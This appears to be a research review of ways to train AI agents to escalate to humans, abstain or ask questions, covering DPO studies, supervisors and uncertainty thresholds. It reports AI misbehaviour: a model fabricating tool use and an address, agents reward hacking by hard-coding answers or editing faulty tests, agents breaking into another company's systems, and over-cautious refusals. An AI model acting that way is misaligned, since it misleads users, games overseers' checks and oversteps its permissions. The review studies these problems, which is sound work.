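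Tasks generated from templates also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If 58 escalation tasks come from five templates, the agent may handle every demand for a guarantee the same way, so a dozen such tasks would add little to what one or two show. If the correlation between tasks from the same template were 0.1 (an invented figure), the 58 tasks would provide about as much information as 28 unrelated ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such grouping are too narrow, and that only a Bayesian method that models the groups was reliable for tests of all sizes.

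Repeating a few tasks is not a substitute for adding new ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it compares, which measures closely how much its outcome varies. Fifty runs of Sarkar's two escalation tasks would similarly show how often the agent escalates those two requests, and so whether an adapter had changed its behaviour on them. They would not show how the agent handles other demands for a guarantee, or the kinds of request that the two tasks leave out.

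### Why one adapter is not enough

Testing one adapter on 232 tasks measures that adapter accurately, but it may not show whether the training method works, because the adapter could be unusually good or bad. Repeating the training can produce a different adapter, since the starting weights and the order of the pairs usually depend on chance. With only 20 pairs, the selection of pairs could also affect the result.

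Suppose the true recall of escalation-aware and answer-quality adapters varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for each kind. These figures are invented, since no one has measured the variation for this kind of training. If escalation-aware adapters were better by 25 points on average, comparing one adapter of each kind on 58 escalation tasks would detect the difference only about a third of the time, instead of the 80% expected without variation between runs. Unlimited test tasks would raise this to only 42%, while testing five adapters of each kind on the same 58 tasks would raise it to about 64%. The calculation assumes that the researcher already knows how much the adapters vary, which can't be estimated from one adapter of each kind.

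Sarkar's main conclusion is a call for several seeds and larger test sets. However, the two runs do not measure how much training varies, because they repeat only the untrained base model and the answer-quality adapters were trained on different numbers of pairs. Training several adapters on the same pairs with different seeds, and testing each one more than once, would separate the variation between adapters from the variation between tests of the same adapter.

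*Recovering Off-Policy Supervision for Speculative Decoding* sets thresholds for calling one method better than another that allow for both the largest shift between GPU models and the spread between training runs. The thresholds are less strict when each method has three training runs instead of two.

### The rule-based supervisor

Sarkar also tested a way of increasing escalation without training. A supervisor program outside the language model enforces the guardrails on citations and competence. When an answer cites no provision, for instance, the supervisor blocks it and escalates the case. It logs each intervention with the principle behind it, so an auditor can see why it happened.

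The supervisor's first test used 12 tasks and a weak agent that chose its actions by matching words, with no language model involved.

| | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of escalation | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Precision of escalation | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks with an unsafe action | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Share of citations that were valid | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks completed successfully | 0.08 | 0.25 |

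An unsafe action here is a guardrail violation that reaches the user. At a 25% share, three of the 12 tasks called for escalation. The supervised agent escalated two of them and one ordinary task, and unsafe actions fell from four to one. All of these numbers fit a simple explanation that Sarkar does not give. The agent wrote three answers without a citation, and the supervisor turned all three into escalations, two of which happened to be on tasks that called for it. On this reading, the supervisor detected missing citations rather than demands for a guarantee or requests for a legal opinion. In this small set, missing citations often occurred on tasks that the agent should have escalated.

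Sarkar describes this improvement as reliably visible, in contrast to the adapter results. That is reasonable for these 12 tasks, because the word-matching agent and the supervisor both follow fixed rules and should do the same thing every time. The rate on new tasks is much less certain. For two escalations out of three, the exact 95% interval is 9% to 99%.

In both GPU runs the supervisor never intervened, so its presence did not change any scores. The language model included a citation in every answer, so no answer failed the citation rule, and the supervisor could not detect requests beyond the agent's competence. Sarkar suggests adding a judge to detect them, and notes that a developer would have to check its decisions against escalation labels. Building such a judge would involve much the same problem as the training, since the judge would have to distinguish requests the agent can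 handle from those it can't.

Sarkar reports that when the agent failed to escalate a task that called for it, it rarely reached a final answer, so the supervisor also had few answers to inspect. The agent apparently kept searching or citing until the attempt ended, so the missed escalation in Run B may not have come from answering too readily. Pairs that rank escalating above answering address an agent that chooses wrongly between the two. An agent that does neither would need pairs in which the rejected attempt never finishes, or a rule that escalates the case when the agent runs out of steps.

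## DPO studies that reward abstaining, asking or caution

Sarkar trained an escalation-aware adapter on 20 preference pairs and saw no effect on two escalation tasks. Other researchers have used DPO to teach related kinds of restraint, mostly with thousands of pairs, and some measured clear changes. In the four studies described here, models learned to admit that a tool was missing, ask for details, avoid risky actions, or make people reconsider a belief. None measured how often an agent handed a case to a person when it should have.

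### Admitting that a tool is missing

Some requests need a tool that the agent does not have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, for example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a tool that did not exist. The model claimed to have used the tool and made up an address.

The researchers wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. The agent received the first request with no tools, and the second with one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether the agent had invented a tool or a result.

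They first made the problem worse with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks, which doubled the model's reward on those tasks but led it to invent something in almost every test. They then tried two remedies on this version of the model, an instruction not to use tools it had not been given and DPO on pairs in both directions.

| | Inventions with no tools | Inventions with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
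|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

When no tools were available, DPO cut the rate at which the model invented them by 34 percentage points. With 296 requests, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven points. DPO reversed about 60% of the damage from reinforcement learning but also erased nearly half the gain in task reward. The model still invented tools more often than it had originally.

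The researchers attribute the lower reward to greater caution. This is plausible, but the reward does not distinguish an agent that refuses a task it could do from one that attempts the task and fails. Counting refusals on tasks where the right tool was available would show whether they are right.

The instruction in *The Reasoning Trap* had almost no effect, whereas giving Chen and colleagues' coding agents an escalation tool and an instruction to use it greatly shortened their runs. One possible reason is that the instruction in *The Reasoning Trap* ruled out an action without offering the agent another one. The models also differed, and the one in *The Reasoning Trap* had just been trained with rewards for tool use.

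DPO taught abstention here, not escalation. The need to abstain is also easier to recognise, because the agent can check the request against its list of tools. The compliance agent, by contrast, has every tool it needs to write a reply to the client who wants a guaranteed 6%, and has to recognise that it should not.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, also taught models to decline when no tool fits, along with asking for missing details. They started from ordinary dialogues in which the user gives all the information the tool needs. ChatGPT rewrote these so that the user left something out and the model had to ask. For a third version, Jung and colleagues removed the necessary tool from the model's list. Pairing the right course of dialogue for each version with a wrong one gave 16,794 pairs:

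| What the pair teaches | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ask for all the missing details before using a tool | 5,181 |
| Do not ask for details that the user has already given | 5,181 |
| Do not decline when a suitable tool exists | 5,303 |
| Decline when no suitable tool exists | 1,129 |

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two of their company's own models, and tested all three on a separate Korean benchmark. Each model had supervised training on tool use first. The scores before and after DPO were:

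| Model | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits | Makes the right tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.639 → 0.917 | 0.826 → 0.913 | 0.843 → 0.857 |
| Company model, 8B | 0.694 → 0.833 | 0.913 → 0.826 | 0.900 → 0.886 |
| Company model, 3.1B | 0.750 → 0.833 | 0.826 → 0.826 | 0.771 → 0.743 |

Jung and colleagues do not state the number of test requests, but the scores are consistent with 36 requests with missing details, 23 with no suitable tool and 70 ready for a tool call. If those counts are right, Llama declined 19 of the 23 requests with no suitable tool before DPO and 21 after it. The larger company model declined 21 before and 19 after, and the smaller one declined 19 both times, so the total across the three models did not change.

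Jung and colleagues blame the larger company model's drop on the small number of pairs that teach declining. The ratio may matter more than the number, since almost five times as many pairs penalise declining as reward it. The drop is only two requests, so it could also be chance. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds a few escalation pairs to a large set that favours answering should check that escalation does not fall.

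### Asking for a missing detail

The evidence on asking is stronger. In one example, a user wanted to convert dollars to euros but did not say how much. Before DPO, the model made up the amount 1,000 and called the currency tool, but after DPO it asked the user for the amount.

On the benchmark, Llama asked correctly on 23 of the 36 requests before DPO and on 33 after it. A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, even under the least favourable split of 13 improvements and three new failures. The two company models also improved, one by five requests and the other by three. Llama's final score is 0.917 (33 of 36) in two of the paper's tables but 0.778 in another, which would halve its gain.

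The model's score for making the right tool call barely changed, so it did not achieve this by asking about everything. Jung and colleagues also gave another copy of Llama further supervised training on the preferred dialogues alone. It then asked correctly on 29 of the 36 requests and declined 21 of the 23, but its tool-call score fell from 0.843 to 0.457. Judged only on asking and declining, it would have looked like a clear improvement. With standard DPO on both the preferred and rejected dialogues, the model also asked correctly on 29 of the 36 requests, and its tool-call score was 0.857.

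The full method changes the DPO loss in two ways. Dialogues in which the model asks questions have more turns than those in which it calls a tool at once, so their implicit rewards add up over more turns. Jung and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average over turns, so that length alone cannot widen the margin. They also subtract a constant, ρ, from the margin:

**loss = −log σ(M − ρ)**

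They set ρ to 2, which raises the gradient weight of a pair with zero margin from 0.50 to σ(2) = 0.88. The weight falls to 0.50 only once the margin reaches 2. Together, the changes raised Llama's score for asking from 29 to 33 out of 36 and its score for declining from 20 to 21 out of 23.

The models got worse at calling tools when training was made stronger with a smaller β or a larger ρ. Sarkar's adapter barely moved from its starting point. A developer who responds by lowering β or requiring a larger margin should also track how well the agent handles the requests it ought to answer.

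Asking for an amount is clarification, not escalation. The benchmark also gives the model a correct dialogue history at each turn, so an early mistake cannot affect later steps as it could with a real agent.

### Whether caution survives later training

Training an agent to write more helpful answers might undo its earlier training to escalate. Several studies found that further training can weaken a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether it also weakens an agent's caution about taking risky actions on legitimate requests.

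The tests came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. In one task, the user tells the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't state the new dose. Before the safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose and stopped.

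A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. To build the training data, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points. This gave between 10,151 and 13,380 pairs for training on either score alone, depending on the score and the judge. Each training run used only pairs from a random half of the tasks, and Plaut tested the trained model on the other 72 tasks.

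Plaut trained adapters for four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Each setting had three random seeds. One judge scored the training attempts and a different one scored the tests, so an adapter could not do well just by suiting the taste of its own judge. With β at 0.05, the average scores over the four models and both judges were:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
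|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives by comparing three of these rows:

**persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)**

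In safety scores, the fraction of the gain that remained after the later training was (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48) = 0.84. The average fraction was also 0.84 with β at 0.1.

DPO holds a model close to its reference, which in the second round was the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that this constraint does not explain why the second round changed the models far less than the first, because the first round had the same constraint.

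A more serious problem with the result is that helpfulness training on its own did not make the models more helpful on average. Three gained about 0.1 points, and Llama lost about 0.3. When helpfulness training followed safety training, it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73 points of helpfulness lost. Because the training had so little effect on helpfulness, it is a weak test of whether helpfulness training would undo the effects of safety training. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled this out.

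The study is therefore evidence that later helpfulness training does not always erase caution quickly, but it does not show what a more effective round would do. A firm could test this for escalation by measuring recall after each round of training and confirming that the later round improved the answers.

The safety training also reduced average helpfulness by a third. Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety generally came with larger losses in helpfulness. Some of this loss is not excessive caution, because an attempt that asks the user for the missing dose typically scores 3 for safety but 2 for helpfulness, while a reckless attempt that completes the task scores 3 for helpfulness. A complete refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so training on safety alone does not reward asking a useful question over refusing.

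Training on both aims at once did not solve this, even though the data included attempts that did well on both. This combined training had far fewer pairs, 2,093 with one judge and 3,580 with the other, which Plaut suggests may have limited the models' improvement.

Of the four studies, Plaut's comes closest to escalation. The agent works through several steps, its actions can do harm, and the safety score rewards it for getting the user's permission before taking a risk. But the user who asked for a larger dose may not be the person who should decide on it. ToolEmu also doesn't label which tasks call for a handover, so Plaut could not measure escalation recall or precision. It remains untested whether an agent would keep using an escalation tool after later training on answer quality.

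### Making people think again

An agent can also slow a decision down without giving up the task or asking for information. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to join a group discussion and add what they call "friction", a prompt for members to re-examine a belief. If one person thinks two blocks weigh the same and another has seen evidence against it, the model might ask the group how they could check.

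Nath and colleagues used recordings of groups solving a logic puzzle with cards and of groups working out the weights of coloured blocks. They give several reasons why ordinary DPO does not suit this material.

First, people rarely interrupt each other in this way; the groups did so only about four times per discussion. The absence of an interruption does not show that one would have been unwelcome, because the group may not have noticed the disagreement. A firm's past escalations would have the same weakness if used as training data, since some cases that nobody escalated may have needed escalation. Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o write and score extra interventions to fill the gap, but GPT-4o has its own biases, including one related to length.

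They also object to DPO's assumption that a single reward score can explain people's preferences. People may prefer A to B and B to C, yet C to A, and their preferences may shift as a discussion goes on. Another objection is that DPO ignores text shared by the two responses. This should matter less for escalation pairs, because when two attempts begin with identical searches, the useful signal starts where one escalates and the other replies.

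Their alternative adds a written description of the disagreement. Let ΔR be the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one when the model sees this description, and ΔR′ the change when it does not. The loss is:

**loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²**

It is lowest when ΔR + ΔR′ equals 1/β, so the model has a finite target, which DPO does not give it.

The training sets had 68,618 pairs for the card puzzle and 56,698 for simulated discussions of the weights task. Nath and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and had GPT-4o compare its interventions with those of a supervised model. The table gives each method's overall win rate.

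| | Card puzzle | Weights task, simulated | Weights task, real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| The new method | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |

DPO was weaker than the new method overall but still clearly improved on the supervised model. The new method did better on both of the larger test sets. With real groups, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the margin of error, and DPO won more often on how practical its interventions were, by 92.0% to 81.8%. GPT-4o judged the outputs and had also written and scored the training examples, so its judgements may favour models that learned its style.

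The main limitation for escalation is that every test required an intervention, so the models never had to decide whether to intervene, as an escalating agent must. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a discussion, and they describe when to intervene as an open problem. They suggest a separate program that allows an intervention only when the task is at risk, or a limit on how often the model may intervene. They did not test the model in live discussions.

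### Why these studies found effects

The table sets the four studies beside Sarkar's test of the escalation-aware adapter.

| Study | Behaviour rewarded | Training pairs | Test cases | Over-caution measured? | Training repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | Escalating to a person | 20 | 8 tasks, 2 of them for escalation | Yes, by precision | No |
| *The Reasoning Trap* | Admitting that a tool is missing | Not stated | 296 requests in each of two settings | Indirectly, by task reward | Apparently not |
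| Jung and colleagues | Asking for details or declining | 16,794 | About 36 for asking and 23 for declining | Yes, by correct tool calls | No |
| Plaut | Avoiding risky actions | 11,073 or 13,380 for safety, about half of them per run | 72 tasks per run | Indirectly, by helpfulness | Yes, three seeds |
| Nath and colleagues | Prompting people to reconsider | 68,618 and 56,698 | Up to 500 prompts per data set | No | Apparently not |

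The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Judging by their training sets and batch sizes, Jung and colleagues updated their model about 2,000 times and Plaut roughly 700 to 800 times for safety, while Sarkar used 30 updates. When Jung and colleagues used only half of their pairs, Llama asked correctly on 28 of the 36 requests instead of 33, but even that half had more than 8,000 pairs. A small set may still help, since violations dropped after training on 28 pairs in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*.

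Test size could explain the contrast even if the training worked equally well in both studies. In *The Reasoning Trap*, DPO cut the rate of inventions from 90.2% to 55.8%. If the researchers had tested each version of the model on only two requests, as Sarkar did with escalation, the DPO version would have looked no better than the original about 40% of the time.

The models also had different amounts of room to improve. *The Reasoning Trap* started from a model that failed at least nine times out of ten, and Plaut's models averaged less than half of the maximum safety score. In the run that tested the escalation-aware adapter, Sarkar's base model already escalated one of the two tasks, so the adapter could have improved on at most one.

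The studies also drew their preferred responses from different sources. Sarkar's pairs came from the agent's own attempts, which may have included few good escalations. Plaut added attempts by OpenAI models because the open models had produced too few safe ones. Jung and colleagues used dialogues that ChatGPT had rewritten to train models that had already learned to use tools through supervised training.

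Finally, some of the decisions were probably easier to learn. A model can detect a missing tool or amount by comparing the request with a list. Deciding that a compliance officer should handle a request takes more judgement, unless the agent just learns to recognise the templates.

No study has isolated any of these differences. Plaut's design could separate some of them, because it has a larger test set and repeated training. Training on only 20 safety pairs for 30 steps, with the same models and 72 test tasks, would show how much of the effect depends on the amount of training. Keeping the full number of pairs but replacing the other models' attempts with the agent's own would test whether the source of the examples matters.

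## Other ways to change the same decision

Even if a larger trial showed that escalation-aware DPO works, a developer would have reason to use it only if it beat the alternatives. The developer could instead train the model on worked examples, reward it for useful questions, give it a tool for reporting problems, or let a separate program decide when to escalate. The last two don't change the model's weights.

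### Teaching the calculation

Before training any model, DiSorbo and Ju tried to improve the decision with prompts. Every prompt included the hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They also told the model that a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, let it reason at greater length, or did both. Under that ratio, the model should escalate when its prediction is less than 75% likely to be correct. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this rule.

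| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost sentence made little difference to Qwen unless the model was also allowed to reason for longer. Longer reasoning alone did not help either, because Qwen's predictions improved but it escalated less and so acted too often. The rows without the cost sentence are hard to interpret, because the models were scored against a threshold they had not been given.

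DiSorbo and Ju then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost rule. For example, when the hint gives an accuracy of 85% and a mistake costs ten times as much as an escalation, the model learns to state the error rate as 15%, calculate the expected cost of acting as 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and escalate because this exceeds 1, the cost of escalating. The training prompts covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and four ways of presenting the costs.

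The trained model made the right choice in every test except a few on hotel bookings, where its lowest score was 98.3%. DiSorbo and Ju trace the errors to a case where acting and escalating were equally good, so the wrong choice did no harm.

The model's perfect score on film recommendations, the subject left out of training, is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Only the subject was new, since the film prompts gave the accuracy and costs in the same way as the training prompts. The tests also used the same six cost ratios as training, so the model could have memorised six thresholds. Testing it at a new ratio, such as 6 or 15, would show whether it had learned to multiply.

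The model's score of about 84% without the hint also overstates how well it decides. It usually made up an accuracy between 75% and 85%. Any figure in that range leads it to escalate when a mistake is penalised 20 times as heavily as an escalation, and to act when the penalty is twice as heavy. Those choices are nearly always right, whatever the true accuracy. When the penalty is four times as heavy, the true accuracy matters more, and the model chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases.

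If the prompt supplies both numbers, a line of ordinary code can do the calculation without any training.

Still, training on a written calculation may teach the model more than training on a preference pair. A pair marks which response is better but not why, so the model could attribute the difference to the cost, the topic or a single word. A written calculation includes the cost, so training corrects the model when it reads the wrong cost or multiplies incorrectly, even if it would have reached the right decision.

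The calculation also makes errors easier to diagnose. DiSorbo and Ju could see that, without the hint, the model still did the arithmetic correctly and only its accuracy figure was wrong, which a tool call alone would not have shown.

They describe the written reasoning as critical, but they did not train a copy of the model on the decisions alone, so the reasoning's contribution is unknown. The idea also applies beyond supervised fine-tuning. For example, a developer could build DPO pairs with a correct calculation in the chosen response and a faulty one in the rejected response.

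### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve how an agent asks for missing details. They measure this with a score called Ask-F1:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap in the task, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. A language model plays the human colleague. It compares each question with a list of the gaps and either supplies the missing detail or replies that the question is irrelevant.

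Ask-F1 is awkward to train on because it gives a single score at the end of a long task. Trinh and colleagues therefore reward each question as the agent asks it: +0.3 if it targets a gap, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question that the agent has already resolved. At the end they add the share of gaps found. The agent earns nothing for completing the task. For a task with four gaps, the reward works out as follows:

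| Agent's behaviour | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 questions, both useful | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 4 questions, all useful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 8 questions, 4 useful | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 40 questions, 4 useful | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | −1.4 |

The agent that asks two questions and the one that asks eight have the same Ask-F1, but the one that asks eight gets the higher reward. The reward therefore sets its own threshold for asking. Finding one of four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, while a useless question loses 0.1. If h is the chance that a question is useful, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55h > 0.1(1 − h), or when h is above about 0.15. Raising the penalty to 0.3 would move the threshold to about 0.35. A developer can use the penalty to reflect how disruptive an interruption is, whereas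 the standard DPO loss reflects only which response was preferred.

Trinh and colleagues trained two adapters for Qwen3-32B, one on 120 database tasks and one on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks in each domain. Each adapter improved both precision and recall in the domain it was trained on, so the model was not simply asking more often. The share of tasks solved within three attempts also rose, even though training did not reward success. The benchmark's design partly explains this link between asking and success, because its designers kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking.

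Each adapter also improved the model's questions in the other domain, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. However, every task in both domains contains three to five gaps of the same three types, so a model could also improve in both by learning to ask a few specific questions about every task. Neither domain includes complete requests, which are needed to test whether an escalation agent avoids asking unnecessary questions.

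The evidence on asking is stronger than the evidence on task success, because the 30 test tasks in each domain contain over 100 gaps. Each task changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, and a rise from three solved tasks to eight could easily be chance.

For escalation, the reward could follow the penalty rule directly by subtracting 1 for each handover and 10 for each mistake. But like preference pairs made from an agent's own attempts, this works only if the agent sometimes escalates during training. If it never does, it cannot learn that escalating is penalised less than making a mistake.

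### Learning to do without the expert

In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) also let a model ask for help during reinforcement learning, but they wanted it to stop needing help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on its final answer. The model could consult up to three copies of a larger model, QwQ-32B.

Training then phased out the expert help. At step s, the model received an expert's reply with probability 1/s, or about one reply in ten at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. It had no expert help in the tests.

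The model averaged 64.1% over three sets of competition problems, compared with 59.2% after reinforcement learning without experts and 42.5% before training. The experts added 9 points on one set and about 3 on each of the others. When the experts were copies of the small model, the average was 58.9%, no better than training without them. With Llama-8B, a different model of similar size, the average was 60.7%, which suggests that an expert's different strengths matter as well as its size.

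This approach might suit a compliance agent that keeps asking the officer to define the same terms, because it could learn the definitions. It would be the wrong training for demands for a guarantee, because the firm may still want a person to decide those, however much the agent learns about the rules. An agent trained on replies that disappear would have little reason to keep asking.

### A reporting tool and a written policy

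Chen and colleagues gave coding agents both an escalation tool and an instruction to use it, so they could not separate the effects of the two. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) went further towards separating them, using nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. An agent that cannot pass such a test honestly may reward hack, which here meant writing expected answers into its program or editing the tests.

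Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, both of these, or neither. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times in each condition, which makes 360 runs per condition. The share of runs with reward hacking was:

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
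| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, the number of runs with cheating fell from 85 to 19. Six models stopped cheating, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Gomez excluded models that initially cheated in less than 8% of runs, so the figures do not describe models that rarely cheat.

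The agents did not give up more often. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, according to checks independent of the faulty tests. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5.4 percentage points to a rise of 9.2, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in the share solved.

The policy alone reduced cheating more than the tool alone. The tool's own effect is uncertain because the prompts that introduced it also stated that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. When Gomez added only a short instruction against reward hacking, with neither tool nor policy, agents cheated in 16.9% of runs, close to the 15.0% with the tool alone. The wording may therefore explain much of the tool's effect without the policy.

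Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. With the policy in place, adding the tool produced 95 reports but only 16 fewer cases of cheating, so most of the reports probably came from agents that would not have cheated without the tool. The reports were still useful to the developer, because 153 of the 154 made in the two conditions with the tool identified the actual fault.

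These results reveal little about needless escalation, because Gomez never provided the tool on problems with sound tests. Gomez's agent can also keep working after it files a report, whereas the compliance agent hands over the whole case, so the more it escalates, the fewer cases it completes itself.

Gomez links the experiment to the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later said that difficult tasks without a safe way out had contributed to the intrusion, and proposed training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Gomez's approach needs no training, so it can help with models whose weights the developer cannot change. If the developer does train the model, the benefit of training is the improvement beyond what a good tool and policy already achieve.

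### A threshold outside the model

Sarkar's supervisor took part of the decision away from the model by escalating answers without citations. A program can also escalate when the model appears uncertain, as in *ReDAct*, where a small model hands single steps of a task to a larger one. The small model reasons and proposes an action. The program then calculates the action's uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gave to its L tokens:

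**uncertainty = −(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token L)]**

If an action has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its uncertainty is 0.16. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would hand over only the action with the less probable tokens.

To choose what to measure, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from trial runs as good or bad. The uncertainty of the action separated good steps from bad ones better than the uncertainty of the reasoning before it, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62. The signal is still modest, because the bad step looks more certain in about a third of good-bad pairs.

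The researchers set the threshold to fit a budget, choosing the value at which the small model would have handed over an average of five steps per task on 100 trial tasks. In tests on 400 simulated household tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the average was 3.6. The researchers had expected some difference, because each action by the large model changes what the small one faces next.

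This pair completed 80.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.3% when GPT-5.2 took every step, and it called GPT-5.2 only about 15% as often. Handing over a similar number of steps at random gave 77.0%, but with standard errors of 1.1 and 2.6 points, the advantage is uncertain for this pair. Handovers based on uncertainty did better than random ones with every pair of models, so the signal probably helps, although random handovers to a larger model already achieve a lot.

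Token probabilities measure how sure the model is of its next words, not how likely it is to succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses them only as evidence for a running estimate, b, of the probability that the small model's finished answer will be correct. Suppose b starts at 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. If the next signal was twice as common in past failures as in past successes, the odds halve to 0.75 and b drops to 0.43. The method needs past attempts with known outcomes to estimate how common each signal is in successes and failures.

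Shaikh derives a simple threshold. In the notation of the cost rule, with q as the larger model's chance of being right, κ as the cost of one more step and T as the total number of steps, the small model should hand over at step t when:

**b < q − c_l/c_w + (T − t) × κ/c_w**

At the last step, the final term disappears and the formula becomes the rule for a fallible expert. At earlier steps, it compares handing over immediately with finishing the answer, and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of questions after the first token.

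A better rule works backwards from the last step and counts the value of waiting. In the simulation, it handed over during the answer only if b fell below a threshold that rose from 2% to 8%, then applied a 75% threshold at the end. It gave 96.0% correct answers, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule, and used less computation. Waiting had little downside because each step used only a little computing time. An agent that sends emails or changes records can do harm at each step, so it should hand over earlier.

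Shaikh considers calibration more important than the choice of rule, and proves that with the simple threshold the extra expected cost is at most c_w times the average error in b. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failures produce the same signals as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions handed over fell from 47% to 37%. Moving the threshold could not have separated these failures from successes, because their signals were the same.

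One test used real models, passing coding problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. It confirmed two of the three predictions Shaikh had registered in advance, including that handing over partway through an answer works better, at the same cost, than waiting until the answer is finished to decide. The test used one fixed threshold, so it did not check the rule that works backwards.

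Escalation-aware DPO trains a model to make the escalation decision directly, which Shaikh advises against. If a firm keeps the estimate separate from the threshold, it can recalculate the threshold when costs change and record the estimate for auditors. After DPO, the threshold is part of the model's weights, so changing it may take another round of training.

The external program reacts only to uncertainty. If the compliance agent wrote a confident reply to the client who wants a guaranteed 6%, the program would let it through. Training on labelled cases could teach the agent to recognise such requests even when it is confident.

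Both systems also hand over to a stronger model rather than a person. A larger model can take several steps in every task and return control each time, but a compliance officer cannot. Setting the threshold from a budget would still work for an officer. If the officer has time for 30 of every 100 cases, the firm can choose the threshold that passes on about 30.

### A fair comparison

None of the studies described here compares escalation-aware DPO with all of these alternatives on equal terms. Jung and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same dialogues, and *The Reasoning Trap* compared DPO with an instruction, but neither tested handing a case to a person.

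A fair comparison would start every method from the same base model, with the same escalation tool and the same written policy. It would also give every method the same labelled tasks, in the form that the method needs:

| Method | Use of the labelled tasks |
|---|---|
| Tool and policy only | Improving the wording |
| External threshold | Estimating the agent's accuracy and setting the threshold |
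| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct decisions to copy, with the costs worked out |
| Escalation-aware DPO | Pairs of correct and incorrect decisions |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for the agent's own attempts |

If worked-out costs appeared only in the supervised responses, any difference in results could come from either the training method or the extra information. A second DPO version with the same calculations in its chosen responses would separate the two effects.

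The methods should also be compared at the same escalation rate, because an agent can raise its recall by escalating more. Escalating 30 of 100 requests at random would catch, on average, 30% of those that need a person, and escalating 50 would catch 50%. Researchers could rank the requests by each agent's probability of calling the escalation tool, or by the external program's uncertainty score, and count how many of the top 30 needed a person. Random escalation at the same rate should be one of the baselines.

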